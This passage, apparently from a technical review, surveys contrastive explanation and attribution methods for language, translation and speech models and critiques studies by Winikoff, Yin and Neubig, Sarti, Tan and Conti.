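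In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested explanations of agents that follow hand-written goals and plans. If an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen, the full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of someone else's?" has two, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

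Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. The median trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 instead of 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 instead of 3.17 for the drone. But trust with a contrastive explanation was not significantly higher than with no explanation. People rated the quality of the two kinds of explanation about the same. They preferred the contrastive one in two of six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

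In one scenario, people preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects the foil was the reason. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. People may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at all, and the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready. Yin and Neubig's students could not have this problem because they saw both words on the screen.

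Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it, and neither trust nor preference shows that people understood the system better. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In the exercise study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

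A heatmap's appearance also affects how people interpret it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) cite findings that superficial features such as a word's length distort how important readers think it is, and they study the effect of marking the words next to it. Readers can therefore misjudge a word's importance even when its score is good, and a user study tests the scores and the display together.

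### Replacing the people with language models

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use a language model in place of human readers. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) look for small changes to a prompt that would make a model give a contradictory or less preferable response. Earlier researchers tested such explanations of classifiers by asking people to predict the class. Luss and colleagues had a language model judge the explanations instead, because they think people cannot predict what a language model will write. That is true of a whole response, but a foil narrows the choice to two words, and people can at least attempt to predict which one the model will prefer.

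*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of another model's answer to a question, then had it predict that model's answers to changed versions of the question. Among the explanations based on saliency scores, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Explanations that a language model had rewritten in more fluent prose were no more helpful than those that used a fixed template. None of the explanations were contrastive, but the advantage of whole sentences suggests that scores for single tokens, which contrastive methods usually produce, may not be the best thing to show a reader.

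A language model may also do well on such a test without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies. For example, a model can guess "herself" after "Katherine can't help" without a heatmap. Comparing its guesses with and without the explanation helps to detect this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks both people and language models for predictions before and after they see a model's account of its own answer. Yin and Neubig gave each student only one condition for each word pair, so they had to compare different students or different pairs. If each student had made predictions before and after seeing the heatmap for the same sentence, they would have served as their own control, and a gain of one or two points would have been much easier to detect.

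## Using the scores to see what a model relies on and why it errs

The students in Yin and Neubig's study saw one heatmap at a time, each for one pair of words. Researchers can also compare thousands of heatmaps to find out what kinds of evidence a model uses, or examine a single mistake to see why the model preferred it to the right answer.

### Grouping foils that the same words rule out

Yin and Neubig guessed that if two foils are alike, GPT-2 relies on similar words in the context to choose the target over them. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and did the following for each one:

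1. They picked 500 random sentences from WikiText-103.
2. In each sentence, they computed contrastive maps of the target against each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, using gradient norm and gradient × input.
3. They joined each foil's 500 maps into one long list of numbers.
4. They sorted the 10,000 lists with k-means, an algorithm that groups lists with similar numbers.

That makes five million maps for each target and method. For comparison, they looked up the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of the most frequent foil in a group:

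| Target | Some foils in one group | Some embedding neighbours of the first foil |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | her, he, they, we, it |
| man | fruit, mouse, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, stops, boxes | tab, apps, files, bags |
| go | doesn, causes, looks, needs, makes | isn, didn, does, don, wouldn |

The foil groups follow grammar more closely than the word embeddings do. The foils for "he" are all feminine pronouns, while the embedding neighbours of "she" mix genders and numbers. The foils for "fruit" include "mouse", "ship" and "glass", which have little in common except that none is a person, while its embedding neighbours are mostly food. "Black" has one group of colours and another of nationalities and races, which match two senses of the word.

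The maps also show that "Veronica" and "she" favoured "girl" over men's names, and that "age" favoured "five" over words that aren't numbers. When GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the influential words were often a gender-neutral name, or names and pronouns of the opposite gender. Yin and Neubig don't report how often this happened.

Yin and Neubig selected these examples and don't measure how many groups match a grammatical property. Some groups clearly don't match one. For the targets "five" and "back", the most frequent foils in the group shown are "the", "to", "a", "in" and "and", which are among the most common words in English. Yin and Neubig also found no group for the number of a pronoun, as in "he" versus "they". They suggest that GPT-2 often determines the number when it chooses between a pronoun and a name, or between a masculine and a feminine pronoun.

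Subtraction also limits what the groups can show. Write m_t for the target's ordinary gradient × input map over the 500 sentences, and m_f and m_g for the maps of two foils. The contrastive maps are m_t − m_f and m_t − m_g, and the difference between them is

(m_t − m_f) − (m_t − m_g) = m_g − m_f

With gradient × input, the target's map cancels when one compares the contrastive maps of two foils. K-means depends only on the distances between the lists of scores, so unless one rescales the maps first, it finds the same groups in the foils' ordinary maps, and the target can affect the groups only through the choice of sentences. The group of feminine pronouns therefore shows that GPT-2 relies on similar evidence for "she" and "her", which one could have found without any contrast. Gradient norm discards the signs after the subtraction, so with that method the target does affect the groups.

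### Which earlier sentence changed a translation

Ten thousand foils are unnecessary if the model can supply the relevant one. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studies how translation models use the sentences before the one they are translating. For example, English "they" can become "ils" or "elles" in French, and sometimes only an earlier sentence shows which is right.

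The PECoRe method has two steps. The first finds the tokens in a translation that depend on context. The model translates a sentence with the earlier sentences as context, then processes the same translation without them, and PECoRe compares the two sets of probabilities at every token. The second step looks for the context words that caused the difference. In one example, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with context but would put "ils" after "Sont-" without it. PECoRe takes "ils" as the foil and computes a contrastive gradient norm for each word of the earlier sentences.

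The first step matters because a model can translate correctly without using the context. Sarti and colleagues trained a model to use earlier sentences and tested it on 250 translations of film dialogue. It chose the right pronoun in 83% of them, but it needed the context in only 58%. In the other 25%, it would have been right anyway, often because it defaults to the masculine.

The gradient norms were a poor guide to whether the context mattered. Sarti and colleagues tried to find context-dependent tokens from the share of the total norm that fell on the earlier sentences, and this did much worse than comparing probabilities directly. A heatmap can therefore put a lot of weight on an earlier sentence that made no difference to the word.

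PECoRe's second step is also less contrastive than it looks. As Sarti and colleagues write the formula, the subtracted probability comes from the run without context. It doesn't depend on the context words, so its gradient at those words is zero, leaving only the ordinary gradient norm for the chosen token's probability. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents a later version for systems that look up documents. This version computes both probabilities with the documents present, so the foil does affect the scores.

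Sarti and colleagues also tried explaining the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the context changed the whole distribution. Let p_s be the probability of token s with context and q_s its probability without. Because the p_s always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero, and the gradient of the divergence simplifies to

∇ Σ p_s log(p_s / q_s) = Σ log(p_s / q_s) ∇p_s

A token that the context made likelier gets a positive weight, and one it made less likely gets a negative weight. The weights therefore contrast everything the context favoured with everything it disfavoured, so nobody has to choose a foil. Of the methods tested, these two gradient scores were the most robust at finding the words that human annotators marked as the relevant context, though the results varied a lot from sentence to sentence.

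PECoRe also helped find translation mistakes in Wikipedia passages that had no annotations. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence "they" travel back in a carriage, and the French pronoun should be "ils" because the pair includes a man. The model wrote "elles", and PECoRe traced this to the phrase about the market women. In another passage, the model made an error that no list of grammar rules would have included. It turned the score 26-00 into 26:00, apparently because the previous sentence gave a kick-off time of 10:00.

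The first step is an experiment in which removing the context changed the word. The second step only estimates which part of the context was responsible. Replacing the market women with soldiers and checking whether the model returns to "ils" would test that estimate directly.

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, used minimal pairs to measure how much translation models rely on gender cues. In most cases the models ignored the cue and followed the stereotype. When the cue contradicted the stereotype, they used masculine cues more consistently than feminine ones. A faithful heatmap for a gendered word should therefore often give little weight to the pronoun that ought to have determined its gender.

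### The comma that the model should not have written

Tan and colleagues explained benchmark errors by using AttnLRP to trace the logit difference between the first wrong token and a correct alternative back to the prompt. Prompt tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong token, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the correct one.

In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma rather than the foil, " and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have a clearly negative score, because it is the reason not to write one. It does in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, which Tan and colleagues describe as underweighting a relevant token.

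The opposite pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. In the coding failure where Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min", the "(a" in the function's argument list had a high score. The same token had a much lower score for Qwen3-8B.

A score near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the word. "Commas" might raise the probability of a comma by mentioning it and lower it by forbidding it, and the two effects could cancel. Tan and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they compared attribution methods on the same sentence, AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while plain gradients favoured "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both findings could be true if "commas" had a large positive score, but in that case the small model didn't overlook the word, which instead pushed it in the wrong direction.

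### What the heatmaps explained

Tan and colleagues found that the heatmap revealed the cause of most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many failures on MATH remained unexplained. Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 failures on IFEval, they labelled 70% as underweighting, 5% as overweighting and 25% as both.

One MATH problem shows why arithmetic is hard to explain with a heatmap. Qwen3-0.6B had to compute 1.0175^20, wrote "1.4", and then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". No word in the prompt favours one digit over the other. The choice depends on a calculation with all the digits, and a heatmap can only show which digits went into it.

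The number of cases behind these results is unclear. The filtering rates that Tan and colleagues report imply about 145 usable pairs on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but their statistical appendix covers "all 57". The heatmap left 23 of those 57 (40%) unexplained.

The labels themselves depend on judgement, since someone has to decide which tokens are relevant and how much weight they should have had. Two annotators labelled the cases independently:

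| What they labelled | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | EvalPlus, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the heatmap or graph explain the failure? | 71.4% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 88.2% |
| Which failure pattern was it? | 38.9% | 40.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |

The percentages show how often the annotators agreed. On IFEval, they agreed on the failure pattern in 7 of 18 cases, or 39%. Two people who assigned the three labels at random, in the proportions that Tan and colleagues finally reported, would agree in 0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25², or 56%, of cases. After the annotators discussed their definitions, agreement on the pattern rose to 20 of 24 cases on EvalPlus. Tan and colleagues don't report agreement after the discussion for the other benchmarks, although the main results for every benchmark use labels made after it.

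That rise shows that two people can learn to read the heatmaps the same way, but not that their reading is right. Both annotators knew the correct answer and could look for the word that should have led to it. Unless another experiment confirms it, an explanation such as "the model underweighted the instruction" may therefore mean little more than that the model didn't follow the instruction.

### Following an error through the layers

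When the heatmap didn't help, Tan and colleagues built a graph with one node for every token at every layer. The backward pass that produces the heatmap also gives each node's relevance, but it doesn't give the edges, which represent how much of that relevance came from each node in an earlier layer.

To find the edges, let h_j be the hidden state of token j at the later layer and g_j the gradient of the logit difference there. Hold g_j fixed. The dot product of h_j and g_j is the node's relevance, and one can treat it as a new output to explain. The edge from token i in the earlier layer is then its gradient × input score:

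A(j, i) = h_i · ∇_i (h_j · g_j)

This takes one backward pass for every token in the later layer, which is slow for long texts. Tan and colleagues put several copies of the text into one batch and explained a different token in each copy. For a text of 252 tokens, a batch of 16 reduced the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.09. For 1,508 tokens, the best batch size only cut it from 6.23 seconds to 2.67. They then dropped weak nodes, kept the edges carrying 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers, and removed everything with no path to the final prediction.

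The main example is another IFEval failure. The user asks for names for a tonic, written in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeats it correctly, so the next token should be "<<", the start of the first name. It writes "First" instead. The logit for "First" is 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which makes "First" about 190 times as likely.

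In the heatmap, "First" in the prompt has a large positive score, while "<<" and "brackets" have substantial negative ones. In the graph, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grows at a similar rate until layer 16, where the absolute relevance of "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First". After that, "First" makes large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ends up ahead.

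This describes the contest in detail but doesn't explain why the model preferred "First". In the prompt, the sentence right after the request begins with "First", so the model probably just kept copying. The heatmap already highlighted that word, yet Tan and colleagues classed this as a case that input scores barely explained. Another reader could have put it in the other category.

They also looked for types of failure in the graphs of the 23 cases that the heatmaps left unexplained, and mostly didn't find any. They sorted the cases into three groups, one with only three cases, by how quickly relevance built up over the layers. The groups were unrelated to whether the relevance came from the context, the start-of-text marker or the final position itself.

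Two patterns did hold when Tan and colleagues averaged over all 23 graphs. The influence of context words peaked in the middle layers, and the biggest changes came late, mostly between layers 20 and 26 of 28. They conclude that attempts to correct such errors should focus on the last six to eight layers. But all 23 graphs come from failures, so we don't know whether correct predictions show the same patterns. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the failures visible in the heatmaps arose in the middle layers, although they built no graphs for those cases in this analysis.

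### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval cases that Qwen3-0.6B had got wrong. The logit differences usually moved towards the right token, and the larger models corrected most of the errors. They then added up the scores in three parts of the input: the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The instruction's total wasn't negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger two, where the totals for the other two parts were also more negative. In the cases that stayed wrong, the totals hardly changed with model size.

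They ran a similar comparison on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of training. They collected failures from an early checkpoint, 1,000 steps into training on example answers, and tracked them through 12 later checkpoints. The logit difference fell steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and again between 8,000 and 10,000. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the scores even more negative. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed them less.

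Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that models improve for the right reasons. Part of the pattern would appear anyway, because AttnLRP scores add up to the logit difference, apart from biases and the relevance lost at the softmax. When the logit difference falls, some scores have to become more negative, and in the cases that stayed wrong there was less change to distribute. The informative result is that some of the change was in the instruction's scores.

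The cases were also selected because the 0.6B model failed on them by more than one logit. Even a second model that was no better overall would make different mistakes, so on average it would favor these wrong answers less strongly. Testing the 4B model's failures on the 0.6B model would show how much of the shift comes from this selection.

### Removing the error and reaching the foil

The most direct test of these explanations is to mask the tokens that supposedly caused the error. Tan and colleagues took 60 random failures from the four benchmarks, ranked the input tokens by score, and masked them from the top until the model's first choice was no longer the wrong token:

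| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (attention weights held constant) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP found tokens that mattered, and both did better than the plain gradient. The difference between the two is small, and Tan and colleagues say either would work.

The last column is called the "fix rate", but masking may only have replaced one mistake with another. In the itinerary example, the test counts any token after "halls" other than a comma as a success, even a full stop, a semicolon or a nonsense word. The explanation was about the choice between a comma and " and", but the test doesn't check whether the model then predicts " and".

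Tan and colleagues also didn't report results for AttnLRP on the wrong token's logit alone, so the test can't show that the contrast helped. They didn't mask random tokens either, which would have shown how easily these predictions change. Some pairs had a logit difference only just above 1, so almost any damage to the prompt might have changed the prediction. Their advice to use heatmaps to find the part of a prompt that needs rewording is reasonable, but a shorter list of tokens to mask doesn't necessarily lead to a better prompt.

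Conti, Fucci and colleagues ran both missing checks on speech translation. English "I am curious" doesn't mark gender, but Italian needs "curioso" or "curiosa", and a speech translation model may use the speaker's voice to choose. In *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), they masked parts of the sound spectrogram and first scored each part by how much masking it reduced the probability of the target minus that of the foil. For translations into French, the resulting maps had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps, so including the foil had changed them very little.

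The reason is that the model gave the target nearly all the probability. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.95 and "curioso" 0.01, and masking a stretch of sound makes the whole word harder to hear, so that both probabilities fall by about half, to 0.45 and 0.005. The difference score is 0.50 − 0.005, or 0.495, although the masked sound had no bearing on gender. Conti and colleagues therefore used the target's share of the two words' combined probability:

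p_t / (p_t + p_f)

In the example, the share goes from 0.990 to 0.989, so the score is almost zero, as it should be. If masking had made the two words equally likely, the share would have dropped to 0.5. Maps based on this score had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ordinary ones.

For two single tokens in the same context, this share equals 1 / (1 + e^−(z_t − z_f)), so it depends only on the logit difference. The 0.93 is therefore a reason for caution about probability differences, which Inseq's examples use, and not about the logit differences in Tan and colleagues' study. It also shows that a map with a foil in its formula can still be an ordinary map in practice, so the two need to be compared.

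Their masking test measures coverage, the share of cases in which the model still produces one of the two words, and the flip rate, the share of those cases in which it switches to the foil. With the probability difference, coverage fell below 20% after they masked just 2% of the spectrogram, because the masking destroyed the word along with its gender. With the relative score, coverage was still above 30% after they masked 20%. Masking also had the predicted effect on gender. When they removed the top 5%, more than 70% of the feminine words still covered became masculine, though only about 30% of masculine words became feminine.

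### What speech models use to choose a gender

The same group (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) then used this method in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* to study how the models choose the gender when translating from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They analysed the cases in which masking up to 20% of the spectrogram changed the gender, which were 37% to 47% of the total, depending on the model and language.

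When models judged a speaker's gender, the scores were higher in the range of the first two formants than in the pitch range. These formants are resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ between men's and women's voices. Most researchers had assumed that models rely on pitch, which may still play a part, since nearly every successful mask included some of the pitch range.

The maps also showed where in the sentence the models found this information. In the more accurate kind of model, the highest-scoring word was "I" in 36% to 46% of the cases that flipped, compared with 25% to 33% of all cases. "I" has no gender in English, but it refers to the speaker and is spoken in the speaker's voice. The model seems to use it as a text model would use "she" or "he", which a search limited to gendered words would have missed.

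The method also helped explain the uneven flip rates. In that model, masking changed the gender of 52% to 67% of feminine words but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. When Conti and colleagues removed all the audio, the model favoured masculine forms, with an average preference of 0.74 to 0.81. If masculine is the default, there is no particular sound behind it to mask. A contrastive map for a default choice can therefore look weak even when the method works well.

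These are small models trained on one dataset, with 309 to 453 gendered words per language. Still, the conclusions have stronger support than a heatmap alone would give, because the analysis includes only cases where removing the highlighted sound changed the model's answer.

### Later work in 2026

Some newer work uses the same scores without a foil. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while an image-and-text model generates its answer, to reduce hallucinations. The paper's appendix describes total relevance as constant across layers, although AttnLRP loses some of it at every softmax.

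Other work casts doubt on graphs built with AttnLRP. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also explain a logit difference, but they divide it among a model's internal components instead of the input tokens. Their method learns the scores by experiment:

1. It runs the model on two prompts with different right answers, such as two versions of a sentence with the names changed.
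2. It picks a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are, while it replaces the others with their values from the second prompt.
3. It adjusts the scores so that the model goes on preferring the first prompt's answer to the second's.

After many rounds with different values of k, the scores rank the components from most to least important. Arora and colleagues tested this method on a standard benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour. The benchmark's tasks include supplying a missing name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The method did significantly better than every alternative they tried, including AttnLRP and integrated gradients. On the benchmark's public leaderboard it scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

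Part of a model can produce a larger logit difference than the whole model, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't guarantee that the right components were found. Arora and colleagues therefore also measured how often the first answer still outranks the second when only the top components are intact. Tan and colleagues' masking test lacked this kind of check.

The result matters for the graphs because their nodes are internal states, and the learned method is now a clear rival to AttnLRP for scoring those. But the learned method needs a second prompt for which the foil is the right answer. Real failures seldom come with such a prompt, and Tan and colleagues list the difficulty of writing one as a drawback of methods that copy values between runs. The benchmark shows that AttnLRP can miss important components in short, controlled tasks, but how often it does so in a failed agent transcript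 of 12,000 tokens is unknown.
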